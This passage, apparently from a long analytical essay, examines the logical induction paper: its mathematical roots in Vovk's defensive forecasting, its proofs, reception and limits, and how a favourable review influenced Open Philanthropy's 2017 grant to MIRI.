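One of these cases must apply, because a continuous quantity cannot change sign without passing through zero. Skeptic therefore gains in no round, whatever Reality does. The same three cases apply to the price of each sentence in the logical induction algorithm.

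*Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* calls the result for two outcomes "mathematically trivial" and extends it to a general class of forecasting games, including those with many possible outcomes. The extension uses the Schauder-Tikhonov fixed-point theorem, which generalizes Brouwer's theorem to infinitely many dimensions.

The resemblance goes beyond the fixed point. Vovk's school restates the laws of probability as claims about betting. *Competitive on-line learning with a convex loss function* explains that, under a typical law, Skeptic has a strategy that never risks bankruptcy and makes him very rich if the law fails. A trader who exploits a market likewise has bounded losses and unbounded gains. Each law with a continuous strategy yields a forecasting method that obeys the law. Vovk and colleagues derived such a method from the strong law of large numbers, simplified it and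 studied it empirically. *Predictions as statements and decisions* cautions that the standard laws are often too weak to produce interesting forecasts. Garrabrant's market avoids that difficulty by guarding against every efficient strategy at once instead of one law at a time.

Forecaster can also randomise, and then Skeptic's moves need not be continuous. Suppose Skeptic buys one share when p is below 0.5 and sells one otherwise, so that no fixed forecast is safe. Forecaster starts from 0.50 and adds a random amount between −0.01 and 0.01. Skeptic now buys half the time, at an average of 49.5 cents, and sells half the time, at an average of 50.5 cents. He therefore gains half a cent a round on average, whatever the outcome, and less if the random amounts are smaller. Vovk (2007), in *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting*, showed that the randomised method can always be derived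 from the continuous one by averaging Skeptic's moves over nearby forecasts, roughly as in this example. Randomising works only if the outcome does not depend on the random draw. The truth of "today's price is below 0.5" does depend on it, so a market that prices sentences about itself needs continuous traders.

A commenter under a later guide to the paper said that Vovk's defensive forecasting should be credited as a precursor. That seems right, but the MIRI researchers could have had the idea independently, since anyone who allows only continuous bets is likely to think of using a fixed-point theorem.

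### The new step

Vovk's Forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast, so Skeptic's wealth is a definite number after every round. In Garrabrant's market, an answer may take millions of days to arrive or never come. The outcomes also constrain one another because the sentences are logically related. The decisive new step is to define exploitation by the value of a trader's shares in every plausible world. This makes it possible to evaluate unsettled bets. It also lets logic affect the market, because each newly published theorem rules out some of the worlds.

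A second difference is that the algorithm requires much less of its experts, the traders. A Kelly bettor needs a probability for the event, and one of Solomonoff's hypotheses has to predict the whole stream of data. A trader can profit when a sentence and its double negation have different prices, without any information about what the sentence means. In their discussion, Garrabrant and his co-authors list this as one of three lessons of their work, along with the merger of Solomonoff's approach with Gaifman's and the continuity of the traders.

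"Logical Induction" credits continuity with protecting the inductor from the paradoxes of self-reference. Vovk and colleagues had come close to this too. In their game, Reality can look at the forecast and choose an outcome that makes it wrong, much as a self-referential sentence can make a forecast about itself wrong. But unlike an inductor, their Forecaster has no beliefs about its own forecasts, and the theorems about self-knowledge and self-trust have no counterpart in the game as these papers set it out.

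The merger with Solomonoff's approach also produced a theorem. Solomonoff's method gives each finite string of bits a weight M, and it predicts as well as any computable predictor up to a constant factor. To compare the two, take new symbols b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on, about which the axioms assume nothing, and read each as a bit that may be 1 or 0. For some positive constant C and every finite string σ, the inductor's limiting probability that the first bits spell out σ satisfies

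P∞(σ) ≥ C × M(σ).

With unlimited time to compute, an inductor does worse than Solomonoff's predictor by at most a constant factor. It also gives positive probability to the set of sequences that encode completions of Peano arithmetic, meaning consistent ways of settling every arithmetical sentence, whereas Solomonoff's predictor gives that set none. So the paper does more than restate an old method in terms of markets.

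A common but less accurate way to state the advance is that Solomonoff presented an uncomputable algorithm and Garrabrant a computable one. Xu introduces the two methods this way in *An Intuitive Guide to Garrabrant Induction*. A commenter replied that Solomonoff's method becomes computable if one limits the complexity of the hypotheses, and that Garrabrant's becomes uncomputable if one removes the limit on the traders. Another reader wondered whether unlimited traders would make the problem trivial, since a trader that knew everything would push every price to its final value at once. They would not, because the criterion rules out unlimited profits but allows limited ones, so prices would still reach their final values only over time.

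### Where the difficulty lay

The existence proof takes up about nine pages of a paper well over a hundred pages long. Its ingredients are simple, and the authors call their way of listing all efficient traders a standard trick. Some of the most striking theorems follow almost immediately from others. One example is the result that an inductor comes to assign high probability to theorems before anyone has proved them. In a list that contains only theorems, every selection of sentences is 100 percent true. The list therefore counts as pseudorandom with frequency 1, and the theorem about learning frequencies implies that the inductor's probabilities for those sentences approach 1.

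Other proofs need more care, usually because a trader has to keep its possible losses bounded. The proof that prices converge, for example, uses a trader that buys low and sells high. Suppose it buys 10 shares before the price recovers, then 100 the next time, then 1,000. It makes money on every batch, but the amount it might lose keeps growing, so it does not count as exploiting the market. "Logical Induction" solves this by never letting the trader hold more than one share.

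The trader that bets on frequencies must also determine which of its shares have settled, and this may take far longer than polynomial time. On day n, it therefore treats a share as open unless a check that finishes within n steps shows that the share has settled. It often waits longer than necessary, but it eventually detects every share that settles, and it always stays within polynomial time.

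A good graduate student who already had the definitions could do all of this, and the same was true of the April papers, but the definitions were the hard part. *Logical Induction* points out that a major obstacle in the field was not knowing what would count as a satisfactory solution. Soares had defended the April papers similarly, by arguing that the achievement was in seeing the right questions. That defence is much stronger for the September paper, because so much follows from its one definition and because most of the properties it lists go back to earlier writers such as Good, Savage, Carnap and Hintikka.

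### Who checked it

In October 2016, Gregory, the critic who discounted the bloggers' praise, asked on the Effective Altruism Forum whether MIRI would publish the result or present it at a conference. MIRI replied that it was submitting the paper to journals and would post updates in its newsletter and on its blog. It did not want to recreate academia's pressure to publish or perish, but it thought this paper could advance its research and start collaborations with academics. Gregory remained sceptical of MIRI's value, though he conceded that the problem would probably fix itself if the result "takes off".

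No journal seems to have published the full paper, though its authors kept revising the preprint until December 2020. They published the shorter version at the 2017 meeting of TARK, a conference on the theory of rationality and knowledge that brings together computer scientists, economists, logicians and philosophers. Its referees would have been familiar with the problem, and they had no evident reason to favour MIRI.

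Acceptance at such a conference shows that specialists found the problem worthwhile and the result interesting and credible. It is weaker evidence that the proofs are right. To save space, Garrabrant and colleagues left every proof out of the conference version and referred readers to the full paper. A referee may have gone through the long appendix, but acceptance does not show that anyone did. The short version also lists only the 12 desirable properties that the algorithm has, so a reader who relies on it would not learn about the five it lacks, which include efficiency and answers to impossible suppositions.

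The full paper's acknowledgements list 13 people for comments and discussions. Most had worked with MIRI or belonged to its circle, but the list also includes Aaronson and Christiano. Aaronson may have been less distant from the work than his blog post suggests, although he may have sent his comments after writing the post. The acknowledgement also doesn't show whether he read the proofs.

Even so, the central theorem is probably correct. Its proof is short and elementary enough for a careful reader to check in a few days, and its key step closely resembles an argument that Vovk's group had already published. But most of the results about self-trust and conditional probabilities are in the long appendix, and a journal referee's report on those would have been useful.

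### What later researchers built or corrected

*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* calls Garrabrant's method the "crown jewel" of the literature on logical uncertainty, which is a small field. MIRI had hoped the method would be used well beyond that field. The 2016 paper predicted that logical inductors could already replace the logically omniscient reasoners in formal models, for example in game theory and economics.

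The work of Oesterheld and colleagues comes closest to this, but they built a separate theory of choice rather than simply replacing the omniscient player with a logical inductor. Their agent faces a series of decisions and receives rewards, whereas a logical inductor only has beliefs. Roughly, they require the agent to test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and to follow those whose predictions of high reward prove accurate.

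For example, suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between 40 cents and a box whose contents depend on a computation too long to run. Under one hypothesis, the box will pay an average of 70 cents in certain rounds. The agent has to try the box in some of those rounds. If it does average 70 cents, the agent should start following the hypothesis. If it averages 30, the agent can go back to taking the 40 cents, but it must still retest the hypothesis occasionally.

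The hypotheses in Oesterheld and colleagues' theory play much the same role as Garrabrant's traders, and both theories limit what these can compute. The theories differ mainly in how the learner gets its evidence. A logical inductor receives proven theorems whatever it believes, but an agent that never chooses an option may never learn what the result would have been, so Oesterheld's theory has to require experiments. He and his colleagues also apply it to games between such agents, where each player's environment includes predictions of that player. They prove a folk theorem, which in game theory is a result that many different outcomes can be stable as long as each player does at least as well as it could guarantee for itself. The work extends the research programme, but it is only partly a sign of outside interest because Demski is a co-author.

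One commenter in the discussion under Xu's guide thought the paper's definition was mistaken. The criterion is relative to one deductive process, so a market could meet it because its designer knew in advance what that process would publish. He thought the definition should require success on every deductive process, because Garrabrant's method is interesting only for being universal. This is a fair complaint about the definition, but it does not apply to the algorithm, which takes any deductive process as input and so passes the stricter test.

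The same commenter was answering a reader who was troubled by another result. A market fails the criterion if it uses the probabilities that an inductor approaches in the limit as fixed prices from the first day. Some trader can still gain unlimited worth in it, even though one would expect such a market to be ideal. The commenter found this puzzling but not damning. He described a weaker criterion that accepts such fixed prices, and said that the two criteria no longer differ when a market has to succeed on every process. He credited Sam Eisenstat with most of the proof. The work was unpublished, and he was giving the theorem from memory, so it deserves less confidence than the paper's own theorems.

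A logical inductor may assign a conjecture a probability of 93%, but it gives no reasons. In the conference version, Garrabrant and colleagues admit that how it updates is "not very transparent". Christiano's group, in its work on heuristic arguments, is looking for an account of the reasons behind such estimates. *Implications of Logical Induction*, a series of forum posts, uses the result to question basic principles of probability and decision theory.

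### Guarantees in the limit

The most serious doubt about the result's usefulness is that nearly all the theorems describe what happens eventually. Andrew Critch, one of the paper's authors, raised this doubt with David Krueger in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). They wanted a theory that could predict what a reasoner with limited computing power will be able to do, so that nobody would need to run a machine-learning experiment whose result the theory already predicted. Logical induction falls short of this because it gives neither an upper limit on what such a reasoner can achieve nor a usable estimate of how much computation a task will take.

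Part of this gap cannot be closed. *Logical Induction* proves that no computable rule can tell us, for every theorem and every margin of error, a day after which the theorem's price will stay within that margin of 1. Suppose there were such a rule. Given any sentence, we could run two searches side by side:

- The first looks for a proof of the sentence.
- The second looks for a day on which the price is further below 1 than the rule would allow if the sentence were a theorem.

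If the sentence is provable, the first search succeeds and the second never does. If it is not provable, its price settles below 1, so the second search succeeds. Either way we would learn whether the sentence is provable, and logicians have shown that no program can decide this for all sentences of arithmetic. The argument applies to every logical inductor. It does not rule out bounds that depend on something we cannot compute from the sentence, such as the length of its shortest proof.

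For the paper's own algorithm, one can also get a bound of a different kind by combining two steps of the existence proof. The trading firm never gains more than $1, and the other traders in it can never cost it more than $2 between them. The copy of trader k with a budget of b dollars has a weight of 2^(−k−b), so its winnings can never exceed

3 × 2^(k+b) dollars.

For the first trader, with a $1 budget, the bound is $12. For the twentieth, with a $5 budget, it is about $100 million. If the twentieth trader is the one who gains 20 cents a share while the market overprices the digits of pi at 0.30, it could make half a billion settled sales before the bound required the price to move. Twentieth is also very early in the list. If the list starts with the shortest programs, a 30-bit program comes no earlier than about the billionth place, and its bound in dollars has more than 300 million digits.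 A better choice of weights would make these numbers much smaller. But the bound limits the number of settled sales, not the number of days, and a sale can take longer to settle than anyone can compute in advance.

Betting arguments can give stronger guarantees than logical induction does. Vovk's Forecaster can prevent Skeptic from making money in any round, including the first. Garrabrant's market lacks that kind of guarantee because it has to handle every efficient trader and every sentence of arithmetic, including sentences that nobody will ever settle.

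Garrabrant and his co-authors defend the result as a first idealisation, which they want readers to compare with Solomonoff's theory rather than with practical methods of inference. Nobody can run Solomonoff's predictor, but its pattern of consulting many experts, rewarding accuracy and penalising complexity is common in statistics and machine learning, where it often works very well. Garrabrant's team expects engineers to find it easier to build reliable systems if they can relate their shortcuts to an ideal method known to behave well.

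This is a reasonable hope, and much useful theory began with assumptions that no real system meets. But the comparison with Solomonoff shows less than it seems to, because working methods can resemble an ideal without anyone having found them by studying it. Another problem is specific to the logical induction criterion, which allows bad prices on any finite number of days. Any finite record of prices, however foolish, could therefore be the beginning of a logical inductor, so no observation of a real machine could show that it violates the criterion. An engineer also could not use the criterion alone to judge whether one approximation is better than another, and would have to rely on the details of a particular algorithm.

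"Logical Induction" does suggest a way to test whether such an algorithm is useful. One would pick a narrow domain and a collection of very fast traders, then use a standard method such as gradient descent to find prices that leave these traders little to gain. The paper does not test whether these prices would come to follow logical patterns in practice, which it calls an empirical question.

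## How one favourable review changed a funder's estimate of MIRI

In 2016, Open Philanthropy called MIRI's research unimpressive and gave it $500,000 for one year. In October 2017, it awarded MIRI a second grant of $3.75 million over three years for general support. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) records the second grant on behalf of Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends. The reason Open Philanthropy discussed at most length for this grant was a single favourable review of the logical induction paper by a machine-learning researcher, whom it did not name.

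### What Open Philanthropy wrote

The 2017 write-up is only a few paragraphs long. Open Philanthropy began by recalling that it had doubted MIRI's approach and had found the technical quality of the work hard to judge. It had also worried that a large grant would look like a stronger endorsement than it intended. It then explained why it was renewing and increasing its support "sooner than expected". It had received a "very positive review" of logical induction from someone who met three criteria:

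- The researcher is interested in AI safety.
- At least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers rates the researcher as outstanding.
- The machine-learning community generally regards the researcher as outstanding.

Open Philanthropy added that it had not previously found anyone who met these criteria to a similar degree and was similarly excited about MIRI's technical research.

The criteria make an expert's opinion of MIRI harder to dismiss. A reviewer who cares about AI safety is less likely to misunderstand the purpose of the work, so MIRI can't as easily blame a lukewarm review on misunderstanding. It is also harder for a critic to attribute a warm review to poor judgement if other researchers think highly of the reviewer. But none of the criteria requires knowledge of mathematical logic, on which much of the paper depends, and Open Philanthropy did not mention whether the reviewer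 had ties to MIRI.

The review does not seem to be public. The reviews Open Philanthropy published date from 2016 and are about three earlier papers. The 2017 write-up gives none of the reviewer's reasons, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewer checked the proofs or took them on trust. The reviewer may have admired the definition or the number of theorems that follow from it, or may have seen a use for the result in machine learning. A funder should care which, because an expert who expects a result to make AI systems safer tells the funder much more than one who only enjoyed the mathematics.

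### What changed and what did not

Open Philanthropy said the review left it with a "much more robust" case for thinking that MIRI's research has "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", given how different it is from other work on AI safety. But it remained sceptical of the research's value, based on the balance of its technical advisers' opinions and arguments.

These statements are compatible, because someone can expect a research programme to fail and still think that its chance of a very large success has become harder to dismiss. Open Philanthropy calls its grantmaking "hits-based", meaning that it accepts many failures for the sake of a few large successes, so a small chance of a very large success can be enough for it to make a grant.

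An estimate of a project's chance of success can also become more "robust" without rising. Suppose a funder gives a project a 5 percent chance of great success because the project's own staff seem thoughtful. If a respected outsider then studies the work and is impressed, the funder may keep the figure at 5 percent but worry much less that the true figure is close to zero. Open Philanthropy published no probabilities, so readers cannot tell how much its estimate rose and how much it only became more certain.

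MIRI told its supporters in *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* that the funder had come to view its technical output more favourably after the logical induction paper. This is a fair summary, and MIRI also quoted the whole passage, including the part about continued scepticism. But Open Philanthropy reported an outside expert's opinion of the paper and did not say that its own technical advisers had come to admire the result.

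Open Philanthropy wrote that it would not generally offer a lab a comparable grant because of such a review alone. The review counted for so much because Open Philanthropy already considered MIRI thoughtful about AI risk and close to its own values, and valued MIRI's distinctive perspective and long history in the field. In 2016, Open Philanthropy had explained that MIRI was distinctive in thinking catastrophic accidents unusually likely and in doubting that robust, general safety measures would be easy to build. Open Philanthropy thought the field would benefit if some people concentrated on how standard approaches could go wrong.

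The 2016 write-up had also listed serious reservations about MIRI that were separate from its theorems. MIRI had very little practical experience of machine learning, and Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream researchers more dismissive of AI safety. The leading machine-learning researcher's enthusiasm shows that the work could win over at least one person in the field MIRI was accused of alienating.

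### How much more money, and why

The 2017 grant came close to the larger option that Open Philanthropy had declined the year before.

| | Per year | Length | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option declined in 2016 | $1.5 million | 2 years | $3 million |
| Grant made in 2016 | $0.5 million | 1 year | $0.5 million |
| Grant made in 2017 | $1.25 million | 3 years | $3.75 million |

Per year, the new grant was worth two and a half times as much as the 2016 grant and five sixths as much as the declined option. Its total was larger than that option's because it ran for an extra year.

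MIRI's plans had grown in the meantime, so the same money covered less of them. In 2016, Open Philanthropy had thought that $1.5 million a year would let MIRI stop prioritising fundraising and expand its core staff as fast as possible. In 2017, according to MIRI, $1.25 million was half of a conservative estimate of what it could usefully spend in each of the next three years. Open Philanthropy usually avoids paying more than half of an organisation's budget, because relying on one funder makes an organisation fragile, and it made the increase conditional on MIRI raising the other half elsewhere. It was therefore giving MIRI about as large a share as it normally gives anyone, up from about a quarter of MIRI's budget in 2016.

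Open Philanthropy also increased its support because it had made several more grants in AI safety since 2016, and so worried less that a large one to MIRI would look like an outsized endorsement. People are less likely to take one grant among many as a funder's verdict on who does the best work. The worry about endorsement had mattered when Open Philanthropy set the first amount. It thought one could make a case for anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose the figure it felt would most accurately signal its attitude. It expected to give similar amounts to academics near the top of the field, though not at the very top.

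This second reason is unrelated to logical induction and could have led to a larger grant even without the paper. The review clearly changed Open Philanthropy's estimate of MIRI's research, but Open Philanthropy did not say how much of the extra $750,000 a year was due to each reason.

The worry about signals was reasonable, though there is little evidence that donors responded to them. MIRI's fundraiser in the autumn of 2016, just after the critical write-up, raised $589,248 from 251 donors, against a target of $750,000. While the fundraiser was still running and well behind its target, Soares wrote that he would be concerned if donors were taking something Open Philanthropy had done as a sign to give less. Gregory, his critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, suspected that the write-up had put donors off, but also suggested that some were waiting to see what others gave. Further gifts in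 November and December made up the shortfall.

### The conditions set in 2016

In 2016, Open Philanthropy had planned to reassess MIRI in more depth after two years. To renew its support at that point, it would probably need to see at least one of three things:

- a stronger and more easily evaluated case for the relevance of the agent foundations research
- impressive results from MIRI's newer programme on machine learning
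- new positive impact of some other kind.

The favourable review does not clearly meet any of these conditions. Open Philanthropy presented it as evidence about technical quality, not relevance, and logical induction belongs to the older programme. The last condition could cover the review, but it is so broad that it could cover almost anything.

Open Philanthropy said in its 2016 write-up that it would probably increase its support if a strong argument emerged for the "relevance and technical impressiveness" of MIRI's research. By late 2017 it had evidence that the research was technically impressive, but its advisers were still unconvinced that the research was relevant. It had also been waiting for a written version of logical induction, which the paper provided.

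The three-year grant, made in October 2017, committed Open Philanthropy until 2020, well past the reassessment planned for 2018, before MIRI had made the stronger case for relevance. The grant did not break any promise, since the conditions were for the 2018 reassessment and Open Philanthropy had always said there was a strong chance it would renew after one year.

### Why good mathematics may not help

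A result can be new, difficult and correct without making AI systems safer. The HOL paper had already impressed an adviser who doubted its value for safety. The advisers also had general reasons for doubting MIRI's programme, and praise for a theorem does not answer them. Some thought that solving MIRI's research problems could be useful but that progress would be hard. Open Philanthropy also believed, partly on their advice, that safety research works best when researchers stay close to cutting-edge machine learning.

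Daniel Dewey, who by then led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published his own assessment in 2017, before the new grant. He was writing about the part of the agent foundations programme that MIRI called "highly reliable agent design", which includes logical uncertainty. He agreed with MIRI that existing theories of ideal reasoning are unsatisfactory and that some mistakes in an advanced system's design could be catastrophic. He also agreed that we should be very worried about any such system if nobody can describe what it is doing well enough to be confident in it. But he doubted that MIRI's research would supply that description, for four reasons:

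1. He had found no case in which anyone had used a complete axiomatic description of an AI system to fix or prevent a problem in it. Solomonoff's predictor and AIXI are close to the kind of theory MIRI wanted, but they did not seem to have been applicable to real systems.
2. A practical system could only approximate such an ideal, and the approximation might lose most of the properties that made the ideal attractive.
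3. Few AI researchers had become strong advocates of the work, including researchers who thought carefully about AI safety.
4. Other research looked more promising, especially training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. To reach a very harmful decision, such a system would have to go through a series of steps that people had endorsed.

Dewey estimated a probability of about 20 percent that MIRI's approach would significantly help researchers build safe AI systems if it reached maturity and they did little other safety work. Accounting for other safety research lowered his estimate to about 10 percent. He thought it possible but unlikely that logical uncertainty would be a necessary part of making systems reliable even if they learn to reason from people. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers had told him that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration, and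 he thought a theory of logical uncertainty could be one too. He considered this a much weaker argument than MIRI's own.

Even at a 10 percent chance, Dewey was keen to fund some of this work, particularly because few others would. But he thought MIRI was already about the right size for the purpose, and was ambivalent about paying for it to expand.

The review of logical induction bears mainly on Dewey's point about the lack of advocates. He had considered that AI researchers might be ignoring MIRI for social reasons and because of how it wrote. He accepted this kind of explanation for MIRI's decision theory, which had also won few supporters, because he had talked to a very small number of philosophers who had evaluated it seriously. He knew of no comparable experts for agent foundations as AI research, and the unnamed reviewer may have been the first. Dewey also wrote that he did not know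 how many strong advocates it would take to change his mind, and that much would depend on who they were and "what story they told" about their interest. Open Philanthropy later published a description of who the reviewer was, but not the reviewer's account of why the work interested them.

In a public reply to Dewey, Soares argued that any system that reasons realistically about the physical world will be uncertain both about facts and about the logical consequences of what it already knows. If its designers understand only uncertainty about facts, they will have to rely on guesswork and trial and error for many key decisions. He expected that a way to keep a system's reasoning directed at the right problems would be very hard to improvise late in development. He compared early design mistakes to the decision by the creators of the C programming language in the 1970s to mark the end of a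 piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length at the start. That decision was still a major source of security flaws decades later.

Soares worried about a safety-conscious team that could see its system was misaligned but could not work out how to fix it in time. He thought a seriously flawed design would most likely fail to work, or misbehave so obviously that nobody would deploy it. He did not claim that engineers would have to prove an advanced system safe before running it. He thought AIXI had had little influence because it combined ideas the field already used, and he preferred to compare MIRI's research with the work of Bayes, Shannon and Turing.

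This is a good argument for studying logical uncertainty, but it does not show that logical induction would help. The designers Soares had in mind must make decisions about particular systems, and a theory whose guarantees hold only in the limit may not improve those decisions. His comparison with Bayes is more encouraging, since machine-learning researchers use Bayesian reasoning to justify practical methods. But Bayes's theorem is easy to apply to small problems, and nobody can run the logical induction algorithm on anything of practical interest. The dispute continued after the grant, and Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, called the approach one of the most controversial and ambitious in AI safety.

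A funder can give money without settling the dispute. A comment in *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work* quotes a 2017 argument for treating safety research as a portfolio. On this view, a line of research is worth funding if it rests on reasonable assumptions that no other group is exploring, and MIRI's assumptions are unusual. Open Philanthropy reasoned similarly when it considered how different MIRI's research was in judging its chance of being very valuable. The argument holds only if MIRI's work is technically competent, because weak research on neglected assumptions adds little to a portfolio. This may be why a review of technical quality had so much influence on a funder that still doubted the work's relevance.

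### How much one enthusiast should count

Whether Open Philanthropy was right to change its estimate depends partly on how it found the reviewer. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose a funder starts with a 20 percent probability that some research is technically strong. An expert who reads strong work has a 30 percent chance of being enthusiastic, since tastes differ, and an expert who reads weak work has a 5 percent chance. The funder asks one expert, who is enthusiastic. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the work is strong is now

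(0.2 × 0.30) / (0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.06 / 0.10 = 60%.

Now suppose the funder asks twelve experts, who judge independently, and we learn only that at least one was enthusiastic. This is almost certain if the work is strong, because the chance that all twelve are unenthusiastic is 0.7^12, or about 1 percent. But it also happens 46 percent of the time if the work is weak, so the probability that the work is strong rises only to about 35 percent. The same review counts for less here than it would if the funder had asked only one expert, because anyone who asks twelve people has a good chance of finding one who likes weak work.

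| What the funder learns | Chance if the work is strong | Chance if it is weak | Probability that it is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only expert asked is enthusiastic | 30% | 5% | 60% |
| At least one of three is enthusiastic | 66% | 14% | 54% |
| At least one of twelve is enthusiastic | 99% | 46% | 35% |
| Exactly one of twelve is enthusiastic | 7% | 34% | 5% |

The last row shows that if the other eleven experts read the same work and were not enthusiastic, the funder should end up *less* confident than it started.

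Of the twelve reviewers Open Philanthropy consulted in 2016, by Soares's count, only Christiano reviewed the logical induction paper, so the others' coolness is weak evidence about it. Dewey also reviewed it that year, and the unnamed researcher brings the number of reviewers to three. The figure for this paper is therefore probably closer to 54 or 60 percent than to 35. The rows for twelve experts look like the right ones because Open Philanthropy had clearly hoped to find someone like the 2017 reviewer earlier, and remarked that it had not managed to.

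The new estimate could be too generous. Open Philanthropy did not say how many other people it had asked about the paper, or how this researcher came to review it. If someone suggested the researcher because they already liked the result, the funder had in effect picked a favourable review from a larger group. The 2016 reviews also matter more if the question is whether MIRI usually produces strong work, because they covered more of its output. But a funder that hopes for a few large successes has good reason to care more about an organisation's best paper than its average one.

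The reviewer's qualifications could also raise or lower the estimate. A researcher who is interested in AI safety may be kinder to weak work on the subject. If the chance of enthusiasm for weak work is 15 percent instead of 5, one enthusiast raises the probability from 20 percent to only 33. But an outstanding researcher may be harder to impress with weak work, and if that chance is 2 percent, the probability rises to 79. Open Philanthropy could read the review, which might have helped it tell which adjustment was right. The public could not, which is a reason for outsiders to change their minds less than Open Philanthropy did.

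All of this concerns only technical quality. Suppose research must be both strong and relevant to be extremely valuable, and strong work of this kind has a 10 percent chance of being relevant, which is roughly Dewey's figure. If the probability that the work is strong rises from 20 to 60 percent, the probability that it is extremely valuable rises from 2 to 6 percent. The funder now considers a large success three times as likely, but still sees a 94 percent chance that the work will fall short of that. Open Philanthropy's change of view in 2017 looks much like this.

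### Other donors

MIRI had to raise half of its budget from other donors, so their opinions mattered too. Several explained their reasoning in public, but Open Philanthropy is the only funder that clearly changed its estimate of MIRI because of logical induction.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, explained in December 2016 why he was giving to MIRI for the first time. He did not give the paper, which had been out for three months, as a reason. His opinion of MIRI's approach had changed "a little (actually not much)". MIRI's efforts to explain its work better had influenced him more, as had the rapid growth of safety research based on machine learning. That research was short of people, not money, while MIRI had just missed a fundraising target, so he thought a donation to MIRI would do more.

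Cotton-Barratt also thought Open Philanthropy had been "bemusingly unfair" when it compared MIRI's output to that of an unsupervised graduate student. He cared less about how hard MIRI's theorems were to prove than about whether it was building a useful theory. Jacob Steinhardt, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, answered that the reviewers had cared about this too and had asked, for example, whether MIRI's definitions suited the problems they were meant to solve. Cotton-Barratt accepted that the review had been at least partly about theory-building. He attributed the remaining difference to trust, saying that when MIRI failed to explain why its work was valuable, he gave it the benefit of the doubt, while Open Philanthropy suspected that there might not be much to explain.

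In the same discussion, a reader who was considering donating to MIRI wrote that they had not heard much about the logical induction paper from researchers outside the institute. They asked whether Steinhardt had read it and whether it had changed his view of MIRI, because their decision would depend partly on his answer. So at least one other potential donor was looking for the kind of opinion that Open Philanthropy later obtained.

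Another donor, who writes under the name Larks, compared the year's output of several AI safety organisations in *2017 AI Risk Literature Review and Charity* and called *Logical Induction* "a very impressive paper". Larks liked how many desirable and somewhat surprising properties follow from one condition on a market. The paper also gave researchers a model of a reasoner that they could use to prove further results before anyone had a practical version. But Larks admitted not really following the mathematics of the earlier paper *Inductive Coherence*, so this praise is weak evidence of the technical quality of *Logical Induction*. The review also doesn't show that Larks's view changed, because it was Larks's first comparison of this kind.

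Larks also criticised Open Philanthropy's 2016 review for not comparing a donation to MIRI with a donation to any other organisation, and was troubled by the personal ties its disclosures revealed. Larks thought concentrating on papers by newer staff was plausibly a mistake, since good recruits can hide a decline among longer-serving staff. But Larks was pleased that MIRI's best work of the year had come from people other than its founders, as this suggested that the institute could grow.

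Admiration for the paper did not last as a reason to donate to MIRI. In *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity*, Larks found MIRI's work so abstract that its quality was hard to judge independently. Larks also came to describe MIRI as a long-shot bet on its own view of how AI will develop, though "basically irreplaceable" for anyone who shares that view. The investor who had expected logical induction to become as famous as Pearl's work on causality made a modest donation to MIRI in December 2016. But on the Bayesian Investor Blog (2016), he explained it partly by his worry that donors were rewarding charities for presenting themselves as opponents of powerful people, when donors should be looking for neglected problems.

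MIRI's income is a poor guide to what donors thought of the paper. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, rising cryptocurrency prices in 2017 led to several gifts to MIRI from people who had suddenly become rich. In April 2019, MIRI (2019) announced $600,000 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, but Andrew Critch, who co-wrote the paper, had founded that organisation, so the gift is not an independent verdict on the paper. The Long-Term Future Fund, in *April 2019* (2019), recommended $50,000 and called MIRI one of the most competent and skilled teams working to improve the long-term future. In its summary, the fund relied on the team's general skill and judgement. It kept the grant small because MIRI already had solid funding.

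Gregory changed his mind most explicitly. In 2016 he had bet Carl Shulman, a researcher who follows AI safety, $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review would not judge MIRI's research more favourably. He later conceded the bet and wrote that MIRI was doing better than he had thought. Shulman had the money sent to MIRI. But Gregory was reacting to Open Philanthropy's judgement rather than the paper, so his change of mind depends on the same unpublished review and does not add a second expert opinion.

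### The later grants

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another grant in February 2019, before the earlier three-year grant had run out. MIRI announced the award as $2,112,500 over two years, and Open Philanthropy raised it to $2,652,500 that November. A committee of staff and outside advisers set the amount. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* explains that the members read material from several organisations, discussed them and voted separately on how to divide a fixed budget, and that Open Philanthropy averaged their votes. It adopted this method because it found it hard to decide how much each organisation should get. It also warned that individual donors sometimes seemed to overestimate how deep its investigations had gone.

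Open Philanthropy's page for the grant, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019), does not mention logical induction or the favourable review. It states only that Open Philanthropy saw the basic pros and cons much as it had in its past write-ups, so readers have to go back to the 2017 page to find the result. Open Philanthropy used almost the same sentence when it recommended a further $7,703,750 in 2020, and again did not mention the result.
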